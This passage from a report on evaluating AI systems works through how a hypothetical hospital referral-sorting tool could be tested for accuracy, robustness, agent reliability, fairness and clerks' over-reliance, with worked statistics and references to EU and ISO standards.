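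Grading with software is much cheaper, but simple rules can fail badly. Ansari and colleagues give an example from PHYBench, a benchmark whose software compares the form of two mathematical expressions. The reference answer was √6 × P/18, and the model gave the equal expression P/(3√6), but the software awarded no points. On PHYBench and another rule-based benchmark, grading errors were the main cause of the apparent failures.

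Testers can often avoid the problem by changing the question. Chandra and colleagues asked for numbers instead of formulas, because using a language model to compare formulas would have introduced errors. Asking for numbers also revealed that two of their questions had not fully specified the conventions to use, so they had to accept more than one answer. For the referral tool, testers could have it write the summary by filling in fixed fields, such as the main symptom and the date it began.

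Another language model can grade answers that have to stay as free text. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together government bodies that test AI, describes this automated grading as increasingly central because it handles large numbers of answers and treats them consistently. But a grader can also make the same mistake consistently, such as overlooking a missing symptom in every summary that reads smoothly, and grading more summaries will not reveal this.

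The testers therefore have to measure the grader as they would any other classifier. Suppose that specialists check a sample and find that the model accepts 98% of the good summaries but also 50% of the bad ones. In the test it accepts 920 of 1,000. The true share of good summaries follows from this formula:

true share = (accepted share − share of bad ones accepted) / (share of good ones accepted − share of bad ones accepted)

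The result is (0.92 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50), or 87.5%, so 125 summaries are bad, although the grader rejected only 80. The accuracy of this correction depends on the specialists' sample. A random sample of 200 summaries would contain about 25 bad ones, which would let the testers estimate only that the grader accepts between a third and two thirds of bad summaries. They should add more summaries that the grader narrowly accepted, or plant errors in good ones.

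### Repeated runs

A language model can give different answers to the same letter. Its developer can reduce this variation by changing the model's settings, but the testers should use the settings the hospital will use. They then run each letter several times and decide how to count the results.

Ansari and colleagues report both a model's average accuracy over four attempts and the share of questions it solved at least once in four. On the corrected physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 79% and solved 91% at least once. The second measure is useful if someone can recognise the right answer among the four. The referral tool would run only once per letter, so the hospital needs the average. The share of urgent letters that the tool finds in every run is also useful, because it shows how much the tool's results depend on chance.

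More runs are not the same as more letters. If the testers run the 200 urgent letters five times each, they get 1,000 results, and at 93% sensitivity the tool finds 930. Entering n = 1,000 in the Wilson formula gives an interval from 91.2% to 94.4%, and the tool appears to pass. But it may have missed the same 14 letters each time, in which case the extra runs have added nothing. The variance, the square of the standard error, shows what repetition can do:

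variance of the average = (B + W/k) / n

B is the variation between letters, W is the variation between runs on the same letter, k is the number of runs and n is the number of letters. More runs per letter reduce only the contribution of W, while more letters reduce the contributions of both. A second run wastes money if the tool is consistent, but a few runs per letter are a cheap way to get a more precise result if it is erratic.

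In a NIST example, the tested models averaged about 83% on both word problems about simple tables and logic puzzles. On the table problems, their results varied less when the same question was repeated, but more from question to question. Two tools with the same sensitivity can differ in the same way. One might always miss a particular kind of letter, which the company can look for and fix, while the other misses letters almost at random.

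NIST separates the two kinds of variation with a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each question together. In its evaluation of 22 language models on three benchmarks, this often gave narrower intervals than simple averages. The model requires extra assumptions, and testing one tool once per letter gives it little data. It is more useful when a facility tests several versions of a product on the same letters. A letter that is unexpectedly hard for all of them may have a wrong reference answer.

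### Letters that belong together

Test items can also be related, so that one mistake is counted several times. In the physics test, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 solved 26 problems without web search and only 21 with it. Most of the difference came from a set of linked problems, in which the model made a sign error early on and carried it through the rest.

The letters from one clinic are similar too, because they use the same form and often come from the same few doctors. Statisticians estimate the effect by dividing the number of letters by the *design effect*:

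design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of letters per clinic, and r measures how alike the results within a clinic are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 400 urgent letters come from 40 clinics with ten letters each, and r is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 400 letters then contain about as much information as 211 unrelated ones, and the tool fails again at 93%. The testers can avoid most of this loss by using more clinics, with fewer letters from each and only one letter per patient.

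### Standards for measuring accuracy

Article 15 of the AI Act sets no method for measuring accuracy, and the technical standards are unfinished. ISO/IEC 4213 covers measuring the performance of systems for classification, which includes sorting letters, and for tasks such as recommendation. ISO intends to replace the 2022 version, a technical specification, with a full international standard and has sent its members a draft for comment. The draft was registered on 29 May 2026, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 4213* from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. A separate standard on evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems, ISO/IEC 23282, was also still in development in July, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an official overview from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

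The first published standard supporting the AI Act covers providers' quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Accuracy will have its own part, prEN 18229-4, in a series on trustworthiness. DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for work on this part in its *AI trustworthiness framework*. That leaves only 16 months before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin, which is a short time to develop a European standard.

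StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard's planned contents as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. The standard will therefore probably help a provider choose and report its measures, but is unlikely to specify how many urgent letters a hospital's tool may miss.

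## Measuring robustness

In the accuracy test, the referral tool found 186 of 200 urgent letters. That result is an average over the letters the hospital happened to receive, so it doesn't show how the tool copes with a dirty scanner or with a clinic that writes differently. Four kinds of change matter, and each needs its own test:

| Question | Test design for the referral tool | Main result |
|---|---|---|
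| Noise: does ordinary damage to a letter matter? | Run the same letters as clean and as degraded copies | Letters lost and gained |
| Distribution shift: does the tool work on letters from elsewhere? | Run letters from clinics, months and scanners that the company did not use to build the tool | Sensitivity and specificity for each group |
| Worst-case inputs: can any small change flip the mark? | Search for such a change within a fixed limit, or prove that none exists | Share of letters that resist |
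| Consistency: does the same request get the same result? | Repeat and reword requests | Share of requests handled correctly every time |

A tool may handle every poor-quality scan and still give a different result when a doctor writes "haemorrhage" instead of "bleeding", and a single robustness score would hide this weakness.

A draft standard from ISO (2025) also separates robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. In its example, a company builds a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background noise is a disturbance inside the domain, while Austrian German lies outside it. Testing the product on Austrian German lets buyers in Vienna know what to expect, but doesn't oblige the company to support that variety.

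### Noise: the same letters in worse condition

The testers make a second version of each of the 200 urgent letters. They add spelling errors to it, print it and scan it slightly crooked. A specialist checks that the new version is still legible and still describes an urgent case.

In the invented example, the tool finds 172 of the degraded letters, or 86% instead of 93%. It loses 18 letters that it had found as clean copies and gains 4 that it had missed:

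| | Found in degraded copy | Missed in degraded copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in clean copy | 168 | 18 | 186 |
| Missed in clean copy | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

The four gains don't mean that dirt helps. A language model can mark the same letter differently on two runs, and borderline letters flip in both directions. What matters is whether the 22 changes lean further one way than chance would explain. If the damage made no difference, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. McNemar's test gives the probability that 22 tosses split at least as unevenly as 18 to 4:

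p = 2 × (ways to get 0 to 4 gains in 22 changes) / 2²² = 2 × 9,109 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.004

Chance alone would produce such a lopsided result about four times in a thousand, so the testers can reasonably blame the damage.

If the testers ignored the pairs and compared 93% with 86% as if the letters came from two separate groups, a standard test would give a p-value of about 0.02. That test accounts for the chance that one group contained harder letters, which is impossible here because both groups contain the same letters. Pairing also reduces the number of letters needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size, the testers need about 175 urgent letters if they run each one twice, but about 300 in each of two separate groups.

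McNemar's test shows that there is a drop, not how large it is. With b letters lost, c gained and n tested, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the drop is:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives a drop of 7 percentage points, with an interval from 2.5 to 11.5. The test plan allowed at most 5, so the tool fails. But the plan should have stated whether the limit applies to the measured drop or to the upper end of the interval. If it applies to the upper end, 200 letters are too few for almost any tool to pass. A tool that lost only 8 letters and gained 4 would have a measured drop of 2 points, but its interval would still reach 5.4.

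The degraded copies contained both scanning and spelling errors, so the testers don't yet know which made the tool perform worse. ISO's draft requires them to test each disturbance separately where possible, then in sensible combinations. The testers can also tilt the page a little further in each run to see whether the tool gets gradually worse or fails suddenly.

They should degrade routine letters too, because damage may also cause false alarms.

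### Distribution shift: other clinics, later months, new scanners

Noise tests start from letters the testers already have. To test for distribution shift, they need letters that differ from the company's data in a way that matters at the hospital:

- **Site.** The testers hold back whole clinics, not single letters, because letters from one clinic resemble each other.
- **Period.** They use letters written after the company finished building the tool, which may mention new drugs or follow new referral rules.
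- **Equipment.** They scan the same paper letters on the old and the new scanner.

Only the equipment test is paired. The site and period tests compare different letters, so detecting a drop from 93% to 86% takes about 300 urgent letters per group, and the specialists have to sort about 3,000 letters to find them.

Performance can fall when the mix of letters changes, even if the tool handles each type as well as before. Suppose it finds 95% of urgent typed letters and 75% of urgent handwritten ones. Its sensitivity is 93% at a hospital where one urgent letter in ten is handwritten, but 85% where half are. Testers can predict this kind of change from existing results if they recorded each letter's type.

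Other shifts are harder to predict. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a study in which Harper and colleagues tested a neural network, trained on a standard set of medical images, on a new group of trauma patients, who were older. Sensitivity barely changed, from 85% to 86%, but specificity fell from 94% to 70%. A test with only positive cases would have missed that fall. With the invented hospital's 45,000 routine letters, the same fall would raise false alarms from 2,700 to 13,500 a year.

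The review suggests that older patients' anatomy or the quality of their scans may explain the fall. The design can't confirm either explanation, because the patients and the setting changed at the same time. Such a large fall isn't typical. Performance was lower on outside data in all six studies the review compared, but in one, accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%.

Performance at one new site is also weak evidence of performance at the next. In *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, researchers trained a model at one Boston hospital and tested it at another, then swapped the two. The model did significantly better in one direction than in the other. Performance also depends on the exact task. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* reports that, at an outside site, a model had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity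 of 81% when predicting with no lead time. For predictions 72 hours ahead at the same site, the figures were 65% and 53%.

Few developers of similar tools have done such a test, so the company behind the referral tool may not have either. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis of the use of natural language* (Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) found ten studies of software that sorts referrals to specialists. Only two included a test on newly arriving referrals, and one of those took place where the developers had collected their data. The review's search ended in February 2024, so it missed most products built on recent language models.

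### Worst-case inputs: searching and proving

To test the worst case, testers have to set a limit on how much the input may change, called the *perturbation bound*. In a digital photo, each colour value of a pixel is a number from 0 to 255, and a bound of 2/255 lets every value move by up to two steps, which people can hardly see. For a referral letter, the bound could be three changed characters, none of them in a number or a negation. If negations could change, a test could turn "no bleeding" into "bleeding" and then count the system's changed output as an error, even though the letter's meaning had changed.

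The approach that needs less computation is to search for a failure. A program changes the input step by step, each time in the direction that most lowers the system's confidence in the right answer, until the answer becomes wrong or time runs out. One wrong answer proves that the system can fail. If the program finds none, a better search might still find one.

*Formal verification* can rule out failures. A program calculates the lowest and highest values that each part of the network can take for all permitted inputs at once. Suppose a network calculates its score for "urgent" as 2x − y, with x between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6, and marks anything above 0 as "urgent". The score must lie between 1.2 and 1.8, so no permitted change can alter the mark. In a large network, these ranges soon become too wide to show whether the mark can change, so the program splits the set of inputs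 into smaller pieces and checks each one, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with one wrong or unsupported answer. It proved the required property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

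Almost a third of the tasks behind the 94% score involved networks with only about 4,000 parameters, so the score makes the problem look closer to solved than it is. Verifiers can also have bugs. One established program gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, so a facility should check an important proof with a second program.

The competition also included harder tasks, based on image classifiers that developers had trained specifically to resist small changes. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the standard-width networks, with 1,000 seconds of computing per image:

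| Images and bound | Correct on unchanged images | Correct, and proved so for every permitted change | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, 10 classes), 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Training a network to provide the guarantee greatly reduces its accuracy. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 photos correctly, while the one trained for the wider bound classifies only 57% correctly, a drop that a hospital would rarely accept.

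Network size is the other obstacle. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but some of the tasks for that network allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers, which are built on the same principle as language models, had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and contributors had simplified them to make proofs feasible. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about a million times larger than these transformers.

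The competition's text tasks avoid this problem by verifying only a small part of the system. A language model turns a sentence and its paraphrases into lists of numbers, and the verifier checks that a small classifier gives the same answer for every point in a box that contains them. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a paraphrase nobody thought of may lie outside the box.

*Randomised smoothing* works with much larger networks because it only requires running them. The system adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the majority answer. If the majority answer has a probability of at least p, no change smaller than this radius can alter it:

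radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58, measured as the Euclidean length of the change when colour values run from 0 to 1. Testers estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. It applies only to the smoothed system and does not cover a version sold without the noise and voting.

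Searching is the only practical option for the referral tool. A facility should reserve formal verification for small networks with a few numerical inputs, such as a machine controller. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the competition, for example, have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters.

### Metamorphic tests and rewording

Most tests need a reference answer for every item. In a *metamorphic test*, the tester makes a known change to the input and checks for a known change in the output. For the referral tool, the rules could be:

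- Replacing the patient's name or swapping two paragraphs leaves the mark unchanged.
- Adding "has coughed up blood for two weeks" to a routine letter makes it urgent.
- Adding the same sentence to an urgent letter leaves it urgent.

The first rule doesn't require anyone to sort the letters, so the testers can run it on thousands of them for little more than the cost of running the model. But a tool that marked every letter routine would pass, so the testers also need rules that require the tool's answer to change.

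*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied 36 such rules to three language models in about 550,000 groups of tests. On average, 18% of the groups broke the rule, with rates from 0% to 80% depending on the rule. GPT-4 did best, with an average of 14%. These models are old, so the rates are a poor guide to current products, but the range shows how much the choice of rules affects the total.

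Some of the violations were false alarms. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview by a member of the same group, explains that these are unavoidable because language is ambiguous, and a rewritten sentence may differ in meaning from the original. Repairs are also harder than in ordinary software, where a failed test can often be traced to a faulty line of code. A company can add a filter or change its instructions to the model, but the cause may lie in the model's training.

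Rewording tests are metamorphic tests in which the answer should stay the same. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that generates typing errors, simpler wording, paraphrases in another person's voice and translations into another language and back. Someone still has to check that the meaning hasn't changed, and for medical text that should be a doctor.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote descriptions of patients by changing or removing the gender, or by making the tone more colourful or more anxious. Doctors and five language models then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit or needed a test or referral. No doctor saw two versions of the same case. GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original texts and the doctors scored 90.5%, but a colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's score by ten percentage points.

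The researchers then kept only the cases in which the majority of doctors gave the same answer to both versions. Averaged over the four changes, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13, while the doctors gained 0.8. This selection partly explains why the doctors' scores held steady but not why the models' scores fell, so the models' losses are the better evidence. However, all five models are well behind today's best.

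In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), clinicians changed their recommendations more often than the models did when a machine-written summary or a conversation replaced the original description. After reading summaries, clinicians recommended managing at home over 30% more often. So if the specialists in a test disagree about a reworded letter, the testers should leave it out of the score.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

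Consistency matters more for agents, since one wrong step can make a long task fail. If the company lets the referral tool book appointments, a tester can run each booking task several times and report the average success rate, the share of tasks that succeed at least once, and the share that succeed every time.

Suppose two agents both succeed in 90% of runs. Agent A has a 90% chance of completing any task, so its chance of completing a given task 20 times in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Agent B always completes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, so it completes 90% of tasks 20 times in a row. Agent B is far easier to work with because staff can learn which tasks to do themselves. Since two agents with the same average can differ this much, testers can't use the average to calculate how many tasks an agent will complete every time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that multiplying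 single-run rates assumes the runs are independent, which is often wrong.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) measured the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time, using 507 business tasks and 20 runs per task. Kimi-K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 87% and 22%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest "every time" result, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, at 58%, but second on succeeding every time, at 47%, because most of its successes came from tasks it completed on every run. A buyer who looked only at the average would have ranked it too low for unattended work.

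A facility can seldom afford 20 runs. With N runs and C successes on a task, these formulas estimate the results for a smaller number of runs, k:

at least one success = 1 − (ways to choose k of the N − C failures) / (ways to choose k of the N runs)

success every time = (ways to choose k of the C successes) / (ways to choose k of the N runs)

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the first formula, and the second follows the same logic. If an agent succeeds in three runs out of five, the estimates for two runs are 90% for at least one success and 30% for success in both. Using the 60% success rate in the usual probability formulas would give 84% and 36%, which understates the gap.

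Testers can also use pairs to compare two versions of an agent, since an update that raises the average success rate may still break bookings that used to work. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves always, sometimes or never, and uses paired tests to weigh the tasks that improved against those that got worse.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these tests. The researchers gave 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 two sets of tasks, with five runs and five rewordings of each task. They also deliberately made tools fail and changed the format of the data. Most models coped well with the faults and format changes, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Over those two years, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy.

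The size of that lag depends on the measures used. For a task with success rate p, the consistency score is (2p − 1)², so an agent that fails all five runs gets the same perfect score as one that succeeds in all five. One of the two task sets had only 26 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. The score for rewording divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, so an agent that lost 18 tasks and gained 18 others would appear perfectly robust. The table of losses and gains from the noise test would show those changes.

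How consistent an agent needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. The referral tool therefore needs a stricter pass mark if it books appointments without a clerk checking them.

### What the standards cover

The international series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029, has three parts:

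- Part 1, ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that gives an overview of the methods.
- Part 2, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods.
- Part 3, the draft with the German speech recogniser, covers statistical methods, which are the ones a facility will use most. ISO registered it as a draft international standard on 2 December 2025. Voting on the draft has closed, but ISO still lists it as under development.

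The European standard is further behind. Accuracy and robustness were originally covered by one draft, prEN 18229-2. A guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), describes that draft as the future foundation for assessing both. Robustness has since moved to a separate Part 5, and DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both this part and the one on accuracy.

Testers can already use the draft of Part 3 as a checklist. It requires them to document the intended domain and the disturbances, and to set and justify a threshold before the test. It doesn't list disturbances or give numerical thresholds, because these depend on the product.

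### Who decides which disturbances are realistic

Someone therefore has to decide how crooked a scan the system must handle. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness has no meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and which disturbances it should withstand. It criticises the planned European standards for lacking this detail and proposes adding layers of more specific standards for particular uses. These would help with common products such as X-ray software, but a committee is unlikely to write a standard for referral letters.

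AESIA's guide leaves the choice of robustness test mainly to the provider. In one of its examples, the provider tests a system that detects false reports by replacing 5% of the words in each report with random words from a large Spanish vocabulary. This is easy to automate, but people don't make that kind of mistake. In a 300-word referral letter, the test would replace 15 words, and if one of them was "bleeding", the correct output might change too. A system could therefore work well in practice despite failing this test, and passing it doesn't rule out errors on ordinary abbreviations.

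The best evidence is in the hospital's own archive. Testers can take a random sample of 500 letters and count how many are crooked, faint, handwritten or missing a page, and how badly. They can also use these counts to estimate how much the 7-point drop matters in practice. If one urgent letter in five is as bad as the degraded copies, the tool misses about 70 more urgent letters a year than it would if all were clean. The archive doesn't include problems that have yet to occur, so testers should add disturbances from the hazard list, such as a new referral form.

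As with the pass marks, the clerks and doctors who handle the letters can propose the disturbances, the competent authority can decide and the provider can comment. The provider can fairly object to a letter that no specialist can read, but the tool should still not guess. Article 15 of the AI Act allows providers to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, and the simplest plan for an unreadable letter is to send it to the clerk without a mark. The testers can then measure how many unreadable letters the tool passes on without a mark, and how many readable ones it passes on this way needlessly.

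## Assessing fairness, human oversight, explanation and privacy

The accuracy and robustness tests show how often the referral tool is wrong. To assess trustworthiness, the hospital also needs to know whose letters the tool gets wrong, whether clerks notice the errors, whether the tool's explanations are worth reading and whether someone could recover patients' data from the model.

### Why trustworthiness is not one quantity

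Three widely used definitions cover different things:

| Source | What trustworthiness means |
|---|---|
| The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI (2019) | Seven requirements: people stay in control of the system; it is robust and safe; it protects privacy and handles data properly; its workings are open to view; it treats people fairly and without discrimination; it serves society and the environment; someone answers for its results |
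| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Seven characteristics: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed |
| ISO's vocabulary for AI | The ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way |

The AI Act reflects the expert group's list, as Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues note. A tool that runs without human supervision would fail the first requirement on that list, while NIST does not list oversight as a separate characteristic. ISO's definition does not specify whose expectations count. The hospital's managers may expect shorter queues, while a patient with a tumour expects to be seen without waiting. For a test facility, the most useful word in ISO's definition is "verifiable", because it rules out promises that nobody can check.

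There is a case for combining all these results into one score. A hospital comparing ten offers won't read ten test reports, and without an official score it may choose the best-known brand. A published score would also give providers a reason to improve.

But a single score requires weights for the different properties, and nobody has good ones. The online checklist in the *AI Verify Testing Framework*, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, has 106 checks under 11 principles, including 15 for transparency and one for explainability. If a facility scored products by the share of checks completed, transparency would count 15 times as much as explainability, although nobody had decided that it should. An average can also hide a weakness. A tool with 90 points on three properties and 30 on the fourth has the same average as one with 75 on all four. NIST's framework describes trustworthiness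 as only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which is an argument against averaging.

A label is easier to defend if a product must reach a separate pass mark for each property. The label should name the version and use that the facility tested, and the result for each property should be public.

### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

A tool has *equal error rates* if, in every group of patients, it misses the same share of urgent letters and wrongly flags the same share of routine ones. It has *equal calibration* if its scores match the actual share of urgent letters in every group, so that about 80% of the letters scored 80% are urgent whichever group the patients belong to. An imperfect tool cannot have both when urgent letters are more common in one group than in another.

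Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 test letters concern patients who need an interpreter, and 40 of those are urgent (20%). Of the other 1,800 letters, 160 are urgent (about 9%). If the scores are well calibrated, the average score in each group equals the share of urgent letters:

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

Here p is the share of urgent letters in the group, a is the average score of its urgent letters, and b is the average score of its routine ones. Rearranging gives:

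b / (1 − a) = p / (1 − p)

For scores, the counterpart of equal error rates is that both groups have the same a and the same b. The left side would then be the same for both groups, but the right side is 0.25 for patients who need an interpreter and about 0.10 for the others. Only a perfect tool, with a = 1 and b = 0, avoids this contradiction. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

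Simple marks have the same problem. If sensitivity were 93% and specificity 95% in both groups, 82% of the "urgent" marks given to patients who need an interpreter would be right, but only 64% of those given to other patients. The company could equalise these percentages only by giving the two groups different error rates.

The testers therefore have to choose a fairness measure, and they should base the choice on which error does the most harm. At this hospital the worst error is a missed urgent letter, so they should first compare sensitivity, the share of urgent letters the tool finds. Calibration matters more if clerks use the score to decide which letter to open next. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* lists ten fairness measures for classification and recommends a decision tree for choosing among them. Eight of the ten form four pairs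 of complementary measures, such as the share of urgent letters found and the share missed, so there are fewer than ten distinct options. The framework also recommends asking the affected communities what they consider fair, where feasible, which for the referral tool means talking to patients who use interpreters.

### The gap for patients who need an interpreter

In the invented test, the tool finds 34 of the 40 urgent letters for patients who need an interpreter and 152 of the 160 for others:

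| Patients | Urgent letters found | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need an interpreter | 34 of 40 | 85% | 71% to 93% |
| Others | 152 of 160 | 95% | 90% to 97% |

The groups may still differ even though the two intervals overlap slightly, so the testers need an interval for the difference itself. Calculated from the two intervals in the table, it runs from about 1 to 24 percentage points, so there probably is a gap, but it could be negligible or serious. If the test letters are typical, the hospital receives about 1,000 urgent letters a year for patients who need an interpreter, and the tool would miss between 10 and 240 more of these letters than if it worked as well for these patients as for the others.

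With only 40 letters, each letter changes the result by 2.5 percentage points. If the tool had found two more, the measured gap would have halved. Testers who compare many groups may also find gaps that aren't there. With ten separate comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is about 40%.

The next step is to collect more letters for the small group. To measure the gap to within about five points, the testers need roughly 360 urgent letters for patients who need an interpreter, alongside the 160 they keep from other patients. One in five of this group's letters is urgent, so the specialists have to read about 1,800, which costs €18,000 at the rates in the invented budget. The letters should be new, because testers follow up gaps that look large, and those gaps are often large partly by chance.

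Meanwhile, someone should read the six missed letters. They may be shorter because the doctor had less time to take the patient's history, or they may describe symptoms in an interpreter's words. The testers can also add the sentence "The patient needs an interpreter" to letters that lack it and see whether any marks change.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, ran a test of this kind on an assistant that checks debt-collection cases for a court in Los Angeles. They ran each of 155 cases through the assistant eight times, using defendants' names typical of women and men from four ethnic groups. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups, and the researchers could rule out differences of more than two points. This is much stronger evidence than simply finding no difference, because a small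 test can miss a real one.

Changing a name or a sentence shows only whether the tool reacts to that detail. If the letters themselves are worse for some patients, the test finds no gap, because all versions of a letter are equally hard. The comparison of real letters will also miss the tool's errors if both the tool and the specialists who gave the reference answers underrate the urgency of letters for patients who need an interpreter.

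Until the testers know more, the hospital could have a clerk read every letter for these patients in full, whatever the mark.

### Testing whether clerks catch wrong marks

Reading a letter in full helps only if the clerk is willing to disagree with the tool. Article 14 of the AI Act, as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), wants the people who oversee a high-risk system to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on its output. Awareness is hard to measure, so testers should measure what clerks do. A trial could go as follows:

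1. Ten clerks each receive a normal day's 200 letters from the archive, with the tool's marks.
2. Each batch contains five wrong marks, most of them on urgent letters marked routine.
3. The clerks know that they are in a study and that the tool can be wrong, but not how many errors there are.
4. Other clerks sort the same letters without any marks.
5. The testers count the wrong marks that clerks correct and the correct marks that they spoil.

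In the invented result, the clerks catch 30 of the 50 wrong marks, or 60%, with an interval from 46% to 72%. The test plan required at least half, so the measured share passes, but the true share could be below half. The interval is also somewhat too narrow because results from the same clerk are related, as are results for letters from the same clinic.

The test includes clerks who work without the tool's marks to help explain the other 20 errors. If these clerks sort 45 of the 50 letters correctly, the marks are misleading people who would otherwise have done well. If they also sort only 30 correctly, the letters are hard, and a better screen won't help much.

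If testers create the wrong marks by flipping correct ones at random, they produce obvious errors, such as a routine mark on a letter that mentions a suspected tumour in its first line. Letters that the tool really missed are a fairer test. The tool missed 14 urgent letters in 2,000, or between one and two in a day's batch, so five per batch is more than clerks would normally see. Frequent errors may put them on their guard, and the trial would then make them look more careful than they are.

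### Experiments on over-reliance

Experiments with doctors suggest that 60% would be a respectable result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

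Training doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% consulted, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% for their reasoning, against 85% in the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14 points, with an interval from 8 to 20. The first group's average includes the three cases with good advice, so if those were unaffected, the loss on the faulty ones was about twice as large.

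Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. But the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed accuracy below the unaided level.

Results look much better when the errors are the system's own and the system is usually right. Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students review court cases with or without the assistant. Students who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster, and they caught most of its mistakes. They also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without it had judged correctly, but they gained more than they lost. The hospital needs both a trial with planted errors, to measure how people respond when the system is wrong, and one with natural errors, to measure whether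 they are better off with it overall, because a tool can help on average and still cause a particular kind of harm.

Opinion surveys can't replace either trial. Epocrates, a medical reference service, summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors checked AI-written replies to patients' messages. Three quarters of the doctors found the drafts safe, yet they sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited.

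Some designs reduce over-reliance. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Half the doctors saw the model's usual accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers tested the two cues together, so the benefit may come from only one of them. The traffic light works only when the other models detect the error.

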